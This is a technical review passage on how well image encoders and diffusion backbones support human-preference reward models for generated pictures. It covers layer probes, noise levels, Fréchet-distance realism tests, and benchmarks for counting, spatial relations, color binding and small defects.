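Adapting the Large backbone added 9.5 points on ImageReward, 5.8 on Pick-a-Pic, 7.6 on HPDv2 and 5.3 on HPDv3. The VAE stayed frozen, so all the visual information the adapted model uses was already in the latent. Adaptation must have changed which parts of that information reach the head in usable form.

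Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using 12 of its blocks and DiNa-LRM's query-based head. Average accuracy over ImageReward, HPDv2, HPDv3 and GenAI-Bench was 70.3% with the backbone frozen and 71.5% with LoRA. On HPDv3 alone, the figures were 73.5% and 75.0%.

The frozen Medium generator is 1.2 points better on HPDv3 than the frozen Large one. Liu and colleagues do not list the Medium generator's results on ImageReward and HPDv2 separately, but their other figures imply an average of about 70.2% on the two, compared with 67.8% for the Large generator. Medium's lead on these two datasets is surprising because Yang and colleagues trained their head on pairs from both datasets and Liu and colleagues did not.

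The likely reasons are differences in how the two probes use the backbone. DiNa-LRM's queries can give some parts of the image more weight and draw on the text features, while DiT-Reward's averaging can do neither. The noise levels also differ (0.4 for DiNa-LRM and 0.005 for DiT-Reward). Frozen accuracy therefore depends on the head and the noise level as well as the backbone.

### Which layers a head can read

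Yang and colleagues then trained separate heads on single layers of the frozen generator. HPDv3 accuracy rose from 58.7% at layer 0 to 72.0% at layer 24, then fell in the last of the 38 layers.

Every layer computes its features from the same latent and prompt, so layer 24 cannot contain visual information that the latent lacks. The 13-point rise shows that the network converts the information into a form the head can use. In the first layer, each feature vector mostly describes one small block of the picture, and averaging these vectors discards most of the layout. By layer 24, attention has had many layers in which to combine information from different parts of the picture, so more of that information can survive the averaging.

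Layer 0 is the closest this experiment comes to probing the VAE latent, but it probably understates what the latent contains because the head discards the spatial layout. A head that kept the layout, like DRM's convolutional one, would be a fairer test.

The fall in the last layers may come from the generator's task. Its final layers have to predict a value for each number in the latent, which requires local detail rather than a summary of the whole image.

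Yang and colleagues measured how similar features are across layers to find out whether different layers contain different information. The layers form four groups, with a similarity of about 0.94 within a group and 0.71 to 0.75 between groups. This pattern is nearly the same for all prompts. A head that received features from two of the groups reached 72.7%, more than heads that received two sets of features from only one of those groups. Yang and colleagues conclude that the groups complement each other.

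However, layer 24 alone is only 0.7 points behind that pair of groups, and the frozen model in the table reached 72.3%. Nearly everything these heads could use to predict HPDv3 choices was therefore available from one layer. Layer 24 may still not be the best layer for detecting a misspelled word, since an earlier layer might represent the letters more clearly even if it predicts overall preference less accurately.

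Liu and colleagues used LoRA to measure how accuracy changed as DiNa-LRM used more of its blocks. On HPDv2, going from 8 to 12 blocks raised accuracy from 74.4% to 82.1%, and going from 12 to 20 added only 1.3 points. On GenAI-Bench, the same two increases added 1.6 and 1.9 points. The depth at which accuracy levels off therefore depends on the test set, so results from a layer probe on HPDv3 alone may not generalize.

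### Which noise levels work best

The experiments on noise levels used fine-tuned models, so they show how much preference information a model can extract from a noisy image after fine-tuning, which may differ from what the pretrained features contained.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of training setups for DiNa-LRM includes training only on clean latents, which gave low HPDv2 accuracy, and training at two fixed noise levels. The table gives accuracy in percent. In each case, the loss treated all noise levels as equally reliable.

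| Noise level in training | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 (clean) | 58.6 | 59.2 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| t = 0.2 | 59.6 | 62.9 | 74.7 | 68.0 |
| t = 0.7 | 59.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 68.0 |
| All levels | 60.9 | 78.7 | 75.1 | 68.0 |

A model trained at t = 0.7 scored only 1.1 points lower on HPDv3 than one trained on clean latents, and 14.6 points higher on HPDv2. Small letters and fingers are hardly visible at that noise level, so the model must be predicting most of the preferences in these datasets from coarser properties.

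The effect on HPDv2 may be large because clean latents contain fine traces of the generator that made each picture. The training pairs came from HPDv3. If people usually preferred pictures from certain generators there, a model could learn to recognize those generators instead of judging quality. That shortcut would work on the HPDv3 test set but not on HPDv2, which has older generators. Noise would hide the traces and force the model to use properties that both datasets share. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

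Part of the drop could also come from the noise level used to score the pictures. If it was the default of t = 0.4, the model trained on clean latents received inputs unlike any in its training. But the same mismatch would have applied to HPDv3, where that model still reached 74.4%.

Liu and colleagues also varied the noise at scoring time. Average accuracy over the four sets was highest between about t = 0.3 and 0.7, and lower on clean latents and at t = 0.8. They suggest that moderate noise best balances keeping the picture's content with exposing features that separate good pictures from bad ones.

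DRM's results seem to conflict with this, since its HPDv3 accuracy fell from 74.0% without noise to 65.1% at timestep 750. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only one level in between, timestep 500, so they would have missed a peak at lower noise. They also used only HPDv3 pairs, and DiNa-LRM's accuracy on HPDv3 changed little with the noise level in training. DiNa-LRM's gain from moderate noise may come mainly from HPDv2.

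At timestep 750, where the input is three-quarters noise on the usual scale of 0 to 1,000, DRM predicts HPDv3 choices with 65.1% accuracy. PickScore (65.6%) and HPSv2 (65.3%) do about as well from the clean images. DRM had the advantage of training on HPDv3, but its result, like DiNa-LRM's at t = 0.7, suggests that coarse image properties are enough to predict many of the choices.

Each noise level might provide information that the others lack. When DiNa-LRM combined features from three noise levels, its accuracy rose by 1.4 points on ImageReward, 2.2 on HPDv2 and 0.6 on GenAI-Bench, and fell by 0.2 on HPDv3. But this gain appeared only when the training loss allowed for more uncertainty at high noise, and without that allowance, combining the three levels lowered average accuracy by 0.3 points. The extra information therefore came at least partly from fine-tuning, and the experiment does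 not show that the original generator had it in usable form.

### Frozen CLIP and the aesthetic predictor

CLIP's image features contain information that its image-prompt similarity score does not use. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which uses those features but not the prompt, predicts 76.8% of HPDv2 choices, while untuned CLIP's similarity score predicts 65.1%. ImageReward, with a partly fine-tuned backbone, reaches 74.0%.

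The features of CLIP-style encoders contain enough information about a picture's appearance for a small head to predict three-quarters of the choices in a dataset whose annotators put beauty and fidelity before prompt match. This is evidence against Zhang and colleagues' claim that these features are "impoverished" in aesthetic and compositional attributes.

The order reverses on Pick-a-Pic, where untuned CLIP scores 60.8% and the aesthetic predictor scores 56.8%. The people who judged those pictures had written the prompts themselves, so they may have cared more about getting what they asked for.

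The frozen generator beats the aesthetic predictor by only 0.1 points on ImageReward and 1.2 on HPDv2, but by 12.4 on HPDv3. The HPDv3 gap is weak evidence for the generator's features, because its head was trained on pairs of pictures with the same prompt, many of them from HPDv3, while the aesthetic predictor was trained on ratings of single pictures, with no HPDv3 data. Even the version of DRM trained from random weights, which also had HPDv3 data, beats the aesthetic predictor by 3.1 points on HPDv3, though it trails on ImageReward and HPDv2.

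A proper control would train a head of the same size on features from several layers of CLIP's frozen image and text encoders, using the same pairs and image size. If that head stayed near 60% on HPDv3 instead of approaching 72%, that would be good evidence that the generator's features are better suited to predicting preferences.

### Encoders and judgments of realism

A second kind of test trains no head. It uses a frozen encoder to compare a generator's images with real ones, then checks whether the result agrees with human judgments. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) did this in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* for 41 sets of generated images and nine encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and an MAE.

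They compared the pictures with the Fréchet distance. Each encoder turns the real and the generated pictures into two clouds of feature vectors, and the distance between the clouds is

FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where μ_r and μ_g are the average vectors for real and generated pictures, and Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices. The distance is zero when both clouds have the same average and the same spread.

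More than 1,000 paid participants gave about 207,000 answers, each judging whether a single picture was real or generated. A generator's human error rate is the share of wrong answers, so a high rate means that people often mistake its pictures for real ones. An encoder does well in this test if generators with a small Fréchet distance also have a high error rate.

Inception-V3, the object classifier traditionally used for this distance, did poorly. On the three higher-resolution datasets (everyday objects, faces and bedrooms), none of the common measures based on it correlated strongly with human judgments. CLIP ViT-L/14, DINOv2 and the MAE all matched human judgments much better, although a smaller CLIP model did not. Contrastive training, self-distillation and reconstruction can therefore all produce features that track realism.

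Stein and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the distance. CLIP concentrated on a few main objects, such as the eyes and lips in a portrait or the bed in a bedroom. The researchers suggest this is because CLIP learns from captions, which seldom describe texture or fine detail. The MAE responded to textures and shapes across the whole picture and gave less weight to the main object. DINOv2 covered both the overall structure and the important objects, and Stein and colleagues recommend it for evaluating generators. The maps are consistent with the theory that captions limit what CLIP records, but they show only where an encoder responds, and an encoder can respond strongly to a hand without recording how many fingers it has.

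The Fréchet distance is also a poor test for rare defects. Suppose a feature equals 1 for a malformed hand and 0 otherwise, and 2% of generated pictures and no real ones have the defect. For a single feature, the distance is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations, which here is 0.0004 + 0.0196 = 0.02. If brightness has a standard deviation of 10 in both sets and the generated pictures are brighter by 1 on average, brightness adds 1 to the distance, 50 times as much. An encoder could therefore represent hands perfectly or not at all with almost no effect on its Fréchet distance.

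Preference also differs from realism. Someone may prefer a watercolor that nobody would mistake for a photograph, or reject a realistic picture that ignores the prompt. Similarity is a third kind of judgment. DreamSim combines DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, after fine-tuning each on people's judgments of which pictures look alike. Two pictures can look alike and be equally bad, so an encoder that agrees well with these judgments may still be unable to tell which picture people will like. In tests by Stein and colleagues, DreamSim agreed well with people's judgments of realism on faces and bedrooms but not on ImageNet, their most varied dataset.

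### Encoders and preferences between generators

Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, tested encoders against human preferences rather than judgments of realism. Their measure, cFreD, takes the prompt into account. If a generator drew cats for every dog prompt and dogs for every cat prompt, an ordinary Fréchet distance would not change, because the overall mixture of images would stay the same. cFreD penalizes the swap because it calculates a distance for each prompt and then averages them. In practice, it estimates these distances from how image features vary with the prompts' text features.

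Koo and colleagues combined 43 image encoders with 43 text encoders and checked how well each combination ranked generators in the order people preferred. The choice of image encoder mattered more than the choice of text encoder. On HPDv2, most image encoders gave strong correlations with the human ranking, but correlations were lower for the MAEs and for SAM, a network trained to outline objects. On Parti-Prompts, the MAEs were only slightly behind.

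Stein and colleagues found that an MAE tracked realism well, but MAEs from the same family did relatively poorly here. A plausible reason is that texture helps reveal a fake, whereas preferences between generators depend more on what the picture shows and how well it fits the prompt. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in their pictures and their use of text.

The HPDv2 results have several problems. Koo and colleagues appear to have used the picture that people liked most for each prompt as the reference, because the real photograph did not always win. If so, a generator that wins often supplies many of the reference pictures, which makes its distance small. Their HPDv2 table also ranks GLIDE first and Stable Diffusion 2.0 ninth out of ten, although Wu and colleagues found GLIDE much weaker, so some of the generator names may be wrong. Plain CLIP similarity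 orders only 15.6% of the generator pairs in the table as people do, even though untuned CLIP does better than chance on individual pairs of HPDv2 pictures. An error in matching pictures with prompts could explain this. The comparison between image encoders is probably more reliable than the absolute figures, since all the encoders processed the same pictures.

In a further test, Koo and colleagues avoided the problem with the references by using the original COCO photographs. Nine newer systems generated pictures from 1,000 COCO captions. The human ranking came from a public leaderboard, where people had judged other pictures by the same systems. Correlations with it fell to between about 0 and 0.3 for most encoder combinations, and only the DINOv2 models did consistently better. With nine generators, even a correlation of 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

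On the same nine systems, the aesthetic predictor ordered 26 of the 36 pairs of generators as humans did (72.2%), compared with 24 (66.7%) for cFreD with DINOv2. ImageReward, HPSv2 and MPS each got 29 right (80.6%). The aesthetic predictor, which uses frozen CLIP features and a small head trained on ratings, came within three pairs of models fine-tuned on human preferences, on generators mostly newer than any of these models. This test ranks whole generators, so an encoder can do well on it and still miss a spelling mistake or an extra finger in a single picture.

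## Tests of counting, spatial relations and attribute binding

A picture may show four cups when the prompt asks for three, or a blue cube on a red sphere when it asks for a red cube on a blue sphere. To detect these mistakes, a preference model has to relate the parts of a scene to the words of the prompt. CLIP often does little better than chance on tests for such mistakes. For color, however, the problem is mainly how CLIP compares pictures with captions, since a simple probe can recover the right answer from CLIP's image features. Image generators used as classifiers beat CLIP on several tests of spatial relations but are usually worse at counting.

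### Tests that change one fact

Most of these tests give a model one picture and several captions that differ in a single fact, such as "three cups" and "four cups". The model is correct if it scores the true caption highest. With two captions, random guessing has an expected accuracy of 50%.

Winoground, published in 2022, uses two pictures and two captions with swapped objects, such as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". In the version discussed here, a model gets credit only if it chooses the right caption for both pictures:

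s(picture 1, caption 1) > s(picture 1, caption 2)

s(picture 2, caption 2) > s(picture 2, caption 1)

Random scores satisfy both conditions 25% of the time. A model that cannot tell the pictures apart gets 0%, because it prefers the same caption for both. A result far below 25% therefore suggests that a general preference for one caption outweighs the difference between the pictures.

ARO uses altered captions to test relations, attributes and word order. SugarCrepe uses false captions that are fluent and sensible, which matters because a model could reject "the grass is eating the horse" without using the picture.

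MMVP covers nine kinds of visual detail, including quantity and position, with 15 pairs of pictures for each. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *un²CLIP* that the pairs are close together in CLIP's feature space but far apart in DINOv2's. CLIP therefore scores low on MMVP partly because of how the pairs were selected. The distance between two pictures in DINOv2's feature space also does not prove that DINOv2 encodes the detail being tested, because the pictures may differ in other ways.

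Preference models differ from caption tests in that they compare two pictures for one prompt. Failure on a caption test may come from the text encoder, so it does not by itself show that the image encoder is at fault.

### Counting with CLIP

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss et al., 2023) introduced CountBench, a set of 540 captioned web pictures, with 60 for each number from two to ten. Each picture also has eight false captions made by changing the number, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right number for 31.7% of the pictures. CLIP also sometimes confused the number of objects with a written number. For example, a search for "nine hearts" returned a picture of 11 hearts that contained the digit 9.

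Paiss and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low accuracy. First, captions rarely give exact numbers for larger groups. In LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned pictures, their automatic filter found more than 158,000 suitable pictures for "two" but only about 100 for "ten". Second, a model can usually find the right caption without the number, which is consistent with the theory of feature suppression.

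They then trained CLIP further with an additional loss:

L_count = −log( exp(v · u) / (exp(v · u) + exp(v · u′)) )

where v is the picture vector, u is the vector of the true caption and u′ is that of the same caption with a wrong number. The captions differ only in the number, so CLIP has to use it to lower this loss. Accuracy on CountBench rose to 75.9%. Training on the same counting pictures without the additional loss gave 44.3%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, barely changed.

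CLIP's architecture therefore allows it to count up to ten fairly well, but little in its pretraining required this. The experiment doesn't show whether the image features already contained the count, because the further training could change both the image and text encoders.

The improvement seems to require a lot of suitable data. *CountCLIP* (2024), a small replication, used 2,000 counting pictures instead of about 200,000, and batches of 5 instead of 32,768. CLIP scored 27.5% on CountBench before this training, and in one version its score peaked at 28.9% before ending at 26.3%. Fine-tuning on human preferences probably teaches little counting unless the preferences in many of the pairs depend on the number of objects.

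Paiss and colleagues also found evidence of a weakness in CLIP's text encoder. They trained two versions of Google's image generator Imagen. One encoded prompts with the text encoder from the original CLIP ViT-L/14, and the other used the text encoder from their counting-trained CLIP. On simple prompts with numbers from two to six, the share of pictures with the right count rose from 34% to 69%. This test does not use CLIP's image encoder, so the text encoder must have limited the original version. The size of the gain is less certain because, according to the paper's introduction, the improved generator also incorporated the counting pictures.

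### Color binding in CLIP's features

Attribute binding means matching each attribute to the right object. A model that only detects which objects and attributes are in a scene would treat "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" as the same.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP on synthetic pictures with two objects. On three datasets, CLIP chose the true caption over one with the attributes swapped 50% to 56% of the time. They then trained a linear probe for each kind of object on the frozen image vectors. The probe for cubes, for instance, predicted the cube's color. The probes reached 95% to 99% accuracy on combinations of object and attribute that were not in their training data, compared with 12% or 25% for guessing.

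As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognize which attributes were present but not which object each belonged to. Probes on these encoders' image vectors reached only 66% accuracy. High accuracy therefore depends on binding information, which CLIP's vectors contain.

A simplified example explains how CLIP can hold this information and still fail to use it. Let a be 1 if the picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, and −1 if the colors are swapped. Let b record the same fact about the caption. If the picture vector is v = (a, 0) and the caption vector is u = (0, b), then

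v · u = 0

whether or not the caption is true. A matrix A that swaps the two positions of the caption vector gives

v · (Au) = ab

which is 1 for a true caption and −1 for a false one. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear transformation of this general kind on captions with swapped attributes. It improved binding on ARO, SugarCrepe and COCO without any change to the encoders.

PickScore and HPSv2 use the same dot product as CLIP, but their developers fine-tuned the encoders, which could have aligned the two kinds of information. This would require training pairs in which only the preferred picture has the colors on the right objects. The probe results also come from simple synthetic scenes, so they may not extend to crowded pictures or to counting.

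A more capable text model may also be able to use information that CLIP's dot product misses. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) argues that vision-language models perceive more than CLIP even when they use the same vision encoder.

### Image generators as classifiers

A text-to-image generator can choose between captions without any further training. One adds noise to the picture's latent, runs the denoising network once with each caption, and measures the error of each prediction:

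E(caption) = average of ‖ε − f(zₜ, t, caption)‖²

The average covers many noise levels t, with the same noise ε for every caption. The method picks the caption with the lowest average error. This error approximately measures how unlikely the picture is given the caption, so if all captions are equally likely beforehand, the caption with the lowest error should be the most probable.

This test does not measure how plausible the picture is on its own, because that plausibility is the same for every caption and cancels out. The test therefore does not show whether a generator can help a preference model judge anatomy.

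*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Stable Diffusion with five CLIP models on ten benchmarks. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is the closest of the three to the backbones of DiNa-LRM and DRM. The table gives accuracy in percent on selected tests, with MMVP averaged over its nine categories.

| Test | CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3 Medium |
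|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, VisMin | 37 | 65 | 36 | 39 | 26 |
| Counting, SPEC | 29 | 42 | 20 | 23 | 18 |
| Spatial relations, VisMin | 9 | 9 | 19 | 13 | 44 |
| Relative position, SPEC | 29 | 28 | 30 | 29 | 43 |
| Color binding, CLEVR | 50 | 52 | 63 | 81 | 57 |
| Attributes, SugarCrepe | 66 | 75 | 70 | 75 | 67 |
| Winoground | 28 | 34 | 32 | 36 | 34 |
| MMVP | 18 | 34 | 34 | 35 | 32 |

VisMin, Winoground and MMVP use two pictures and two captions, so guessing gives 25%. Guessing gives 50% on CLEVR's color binding test.

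CLIP is better at counting than the generators, especially in its larger versions. On SPEC, all five CLIP models beat all three generators. The CLIP models took smaller pictures (224 × 224 pixels, compared with 512 × 512 or 1,024 × 1,024 for the generators), so input size cannot explain their advantage.

On VisMin's spatial relation examples, Stable Diffusion 3 reached 44%, while no CLIP model exceeded 9%. The older generators scored below 25%, so generative training alone does not produce this ability.

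The color binding result for Stable Diffusion 2.0 also helps to separate the effect of text features from that of image features. Stable Diffusion 2.0 takes its text features from OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, but it scores 81%, while the complete OpenCLIP model scores 52%. The text encoder must therefore preserve most of the information that this test needs. OpenCLIP's lower score could come from its image features, but it could also come from compressing the caption into one vector, since Stable Diffusion uses the features of individual words.

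Comparing the generators only with the original CLIP on MMVP is misleading. Their average is nearly twice that of CLIP ViT-L/14, but OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 does about as well, and the even larger ViT-g/14 averages 42%. Jeong and colleagues did not test newer contrastive encoders such as SigLIP 2.

As a classifier, Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 39% across the tests, compared with 43% for the earlier versions, although it is much better at drawing scenes with several objects. This is further evidence against the argument that a network that generates well must also judge well.

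The method is also too slow for most uses of a preference model. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium took about 30 minutes on a data-center graphics card to process 230 pictures with four captions each, or nearly 8 seconds per picture. Preference models such as DiT-Reward run the network only once. Their heads may also extract information that the denoising error does not capture, so a poor result for the classifier is only weak evidence against the features.

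### Pictures from the generator itself

Stable Diffusion 3 did much better on its own pictures. Jeong and colleagues used each generator to generate pictures from GenEval prompts, and three annotators removed those that were wrong or ambiguous. The classifiers then chose between the original prompt and altered versions. The table gives percent accuracy on the remaining pictures.

| Classifier | SD 2.0 pictures: counting | Position | Color binding | SD 3 pictures: counting | Position | Color binding |
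|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.0 | 95 | 84 | 88 | 61 | 34 | 63 |
| SD 3 Medium | 57 | 42 | 53 | 91 | 89 | 95 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 93 | 37 | 53 | 97 | 33 | 49 |

The counting and position tests each had four possible answers, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. OpenCLIP accurately counts up to four objects in both sets of pictures, but is only slightly better than chance at position. The position figures for Stable Diffusion 2.0's pictures are rough because only 19 of those pictures passed the annotators' check.

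Jeong and colleagues conclude that diffusion models can understand the pictures they can generate. They point out that accuracy was higher on the approved pictures than on the full set, so the classifiers do not simply pick the prompt that produced each picture.

However, the same figures suggest that this happens to some extent. Stable Diffusion 3 chose the original number for 85% of all 320 counting pictures and 91% of the 230 approved ones, so it must have done so for about 63 of the 90 rejected pictures, or 70%. By the same calculation, OpenCLIP did so for about 51%. Some rejected pictures were only ambiguous, so choosing the original number was not always an error. But both models were tested on the same pictures, and OpenCLIP's choices depended more on whether the annotators had approved them.

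One possible explanation is that the prompt leaves traces in a picture that the network that generated it can detect, even when the count is wrong. A preference model with that generator as its backbone might then score that generator's incorrect pictures too highly. Fine-tuning on human choices could remove this bias, but a fair test should include pictures from unrelated generators.

Picture size also had a large effect. At full size, with 100 noise levels, Stable Diffusion 3 counted correctly in 96% of its own approved pictures, but this fell to 58% after Jeong and colleagues shrank the pictures, apparently to 512 × 512 pixels. Its accuracy on position fell from 94% to 71%. DRM also works at 512 × 512 pixels, so its backbone may count less accurately, although DRM's developers fine-tuned it at that size.

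### The right noise levels

The classifier normally gives every noise level equal weight. Jeong and colleagues instead fitted a weight for each level using 5% of the examples in a test, and validated the weights on another 5%. This raised Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy from 63% to 98% on CLEVR's color binding test, and from 30% to 42% on WhatsUp A, a test of spatial relations.

The network did not change, so its prediction errors must already have contained the information about color, which equal weighting had obscured. But on SPEC's counting test, fitted weights added only about 5 points. The generator may represent counts less well than colors, or the denoising error may be a poor way to extract count information.

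The useful noise levels were often high. In one example, Jeong and colleagues added noise to a picture and had Stable Diffusion 3 restore it once with a true caption and once with a false one. At t = 0.1, the two results were nearly identical because the picture already determined what to restore. Between t = 0.73 and 0.93, the caption changed the result, but much of the original structure remained. At t = 0.96, the network largely replaced the picture.

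These levels are much higher than the 0.005 that DiT-Reward uses and mostly higher than DiNa-LRM's default of 0.4. At very low noise, a pretrained generator can denoise a picture with little use of the prompt, so its features may contain little information about whether the picture and prompt match. Fine-tuning can train the network to compare them, and the picture features can still contain the count or the colors. But no single range of noise levels suits every task. When Jeong and colleagues used only levels above t = 0.5, accuracy on the color binding test fell slightly, to 59%.

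### Training CLIP to help a generator

Three methods use an image generator to improve CLIP's image encoder. They test whether CLIP's image vectors lack details that a reconstruction or generation task would help preserve.

Li, Zhao and colleagues start from unCLIP, a generator that receives CLIP's vector for a picture and tries to recreate the picture from it. If the vector omits a detail, the generator has to guess it. Their method, un²CLIP, freezes the generator and trains the image encoder E to minimize

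‖ε − f(xₜ, t, E(x))‖²

where x is the picture and xₜ is its noisy version. The encoder lowers the error by supplying details that help the generator remove the noise. The training uses about three million pictures and no captions. Freezing the generator encourages the new vectors to stay in the form that it already accepts, which also keeps them close to the vectors of CLIP's text encoder.

DIVA, an earlier method, uses an ordinary text-to-image generator. Such a generator does not accept CLIP's image vectors, so DIVA adds a trainable layer to convert them. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that this layer can learn some of what the encoder should learn. GenHancer trains its own, less capable generators instead of using a good existing one.

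On average, un²CLIP scored higher on MMVP than the original CLIP models and DIVA, and slightly higher than GenHancer. The text encoder did not change, so the gain must come from the image vectors. CLIP's weakness on MMVP therefore comes at least partly from its image encoder's output, unlike its failure at color binding, which changing only the text vectors could reduce. The encoder's earlier layers may still have contained the missing details.

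The MMVP average does not show that counting improved. Each category has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes the category score by 6.7 points. A statistically significant gain in one category, at the usual level, would require at least six pairs to change from wrong to right, a gain of 40 points, even if none changed from right to wrong. MMVP is therefore too small to detect moderate improvements in counting or position.

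Like other reconstruction losses, the generator's error gives little weight to small details such as an extra finger, so the method may help less with anatomy than with counting large objects.

### Generators that use semantic features

Researchers have also used features from image encoders to improve generators. REPA trains diffusion transformers to make their intermediate features resemble those of an encoder such as DINOv2. Representation autoencoders replace the VAE latent with features from a frozen, pretrained encoder. They train a decoder to turn these features back into pixels, and the generator then learns to produce the features.

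In *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?*, Plocher, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) trained similar generators on DINOv2 features, MAE features, VAE latents and raw pixels. They measured quality with the Inception-based Fréchet distance, where lower is better. Without guidance, the distance was 6.4 for DINOv2, 16.0 for the VAE and 43.6 for pixels. The MAE features allowed more faithful reconstruction than the DINOv2 features, but the generator trained on them produced much worse pictures.

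So features that preserve more detail are not always easier for a generator to learn. DINOv2's advantage may come from how it distributes information. When Plocher and colleagues hid 95% of the positions in a picture, the generator could still recover the overall layout fairly well from the remaining DINOv2 features, but not from the remaining pixels. Hiding a single MAE feature mostly affected its own part of the decoded picture, while hiding a DINOv2 feature affected a larger area.

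This suggests that VAE latents and MAE features lack accessible information about the whole scene more than they lack detail. A denoising network has to build that information in its layers, which fits the earlier finding that the middle layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 predict preferences best. But Plocher and colleagues measured the quality and variety of generated pictures, which shows little about whether the features record how many objects there are or how they relate.

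### Ranking pictures for compositional prompts

Li, Lin and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation*, tested whether preference models can find the picture that best matches a prompt. They collected 1,600 prompts from professional designers in a set called GenAI-Bench, which is separate from the GenAI Arena benchmark of the same name used in the accuracy comparisons above. About half the prompts are "basic" and involve only objects, scenes, attributes and relations. The "advanced" prompts also involve counting, comparison, differentiation or logic.

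The test includes VQAScore, which is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when given a picture and a question such as "Does this figure show 'three cups on a table'?" VQAScore needs no training on human preferences.

For 800 of the prompts, DALL-E 3 and SDXL each made nine pictures, and three people rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture matched its prompt. The table shows how much the average rating improved when a model chose the best of nine, compared with a random pick. CLIPScore is CLIP's similarity score without preference training.

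| Chosen by | DALL-E 3, basic | DALL-E 3, advanced | SDXL, basic | SDXL, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | +0.02 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| HPSv2 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.17 | +0.12 |
| PickScore | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.19 | +0.14 |
| ImageReward | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| VQAScore | +0.09 | +0.30 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Human ratings | +0.32 | +0.71 | +0.57 | +0.67 |

The last row gives the result of choosing the picture with the highest human rating. It somewhat overstates what is achievable, because the same ratings were used both to choose the picture and to measure its quality.

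On DALL-E 3's basic prompts, PickScore did as well as VQAScore. On the advanced prompts, VQAScore achieved about 42% of the possible improvement and PickScore about 7%. Despite its cross-attention, ImageReward did only slightly better than PickScore.

These differences don't show that contrastive image features are inadequate, because the version of VQAScore tested here uses CLIP-FlanT5, which joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model. Its advantage over PickScore more likely comes from the language model, its training on questions about pictures, or its use of separate features for different parts of the picture. The task also suits VQAScore better because people rated only how well images matched the prompt, while PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward learned from choices that also depended on beauty and realism.

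Li, Lin and colleagues examined cases in which VQAScore disagreed with people and found that it counts small numbers of objects reasonably well but makes mistakes with larger ones. It can also miss objects that take up little of the picture. The benchmark's "advanced" category combines counting with logic and comparison, so VQAScore's gain there does not measure counting alone.

Li, Lin and colleagues did not test a preference model with a denoising backbone. The closest evidence is that the SDXL version of LRM agreed with VQAScore about as well as the CLIP and BLIP models did on average, but this agreement does not separate counting from other aspects of how well an image matches its prompt. GenEval scores of generators trained against a preference model are also indirect evidence, because they depend on the training method as well as the preference model.

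The design of a preference model's head may affect counting and spatial relations differently. Suppose one feature is 1 at the center of each cup and 0 everywhere else. Its average over 1,024 positions is 3/1,024 for three cups and 4/1,024 for four, so the average still differs with the count, though only slightly. But if a cup and a plate change places, the average of each object's feature stays the same. DiT-Reward averages over positions, so it can detect the swap only if earlier layers have encoded the relation between the objects.

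A direct test of counting could use pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of objects, with a prompt for each. Let x₃ and x₄ be pictures of three and four cups. A preference model should satisfy both

s(x₃, "three cups") > s(x₄, "three cups")

s(x₄, "four cups") > s(x₃, "four cups")

A model that prefers the same picture in both conditions fails one of them. Running DiT-Reward, HPSv3 and PickScore on the same pairs, with pictures from a generator unrelated to any of their backbones, would show which of them use the count. Probes trained on frozen features from the same pictures could then show whether a model that fails lacks the information or has it but does not use it.

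## Tests of rendered text, anatomy and local defects

A misspelled word or an extra finger usually covers a small part of a picture, so shrinking or compressing the picture can remove the defect before the backbone computes any features. There are good measurements of this loss for text and faces. The VAE of Stable Diffusion 3.5 preserves nearly all but the smallest text at 1,024 pixels, but at 512 pixels, the size DRM uses, it makes many of the same words unreadable. There is much less evidence on how well each backbone represents the letters and hands that survive, because the DiNa-LRM and DRM papers report accuracy by dataset, not by attribute.

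### How much of a small defect reaches the backbone

A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image might have letters 20 pixels tall and a hand 100 pixels across. HPSv2 shrinks each side by a factor of 4.57, which reduces the letters to 4.4 pixels and the hand to 22 pixels, so the hand spans about one and a half patches. The VAE of Stable Diffusion 3.5 can take the image at full size and shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so the letters span 2.5 latent cells and the hand spans 12.5.

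Each latent cell holds 16 numbers, and the whole latent holds 262,144, which is 1/12 of the picture's 3,145,728 color values. A VAE with four numbers per cell, such as SDXL's, keeps 1/48 as many numbers as the picture has color values.

The hand takes up about 2,500 numbers in the 16-channel latent and about 1,400 color values in HPSv2's input. But if the picture is first shrunk to 512 × 512 pixels, as in DRM, the hand takes up only 625 latent numbers. A denoising backbone therefore does not automatically receive more detail than CLIP, although these counts do not measure information directly, because a VAE learns to store pictures efficiently.

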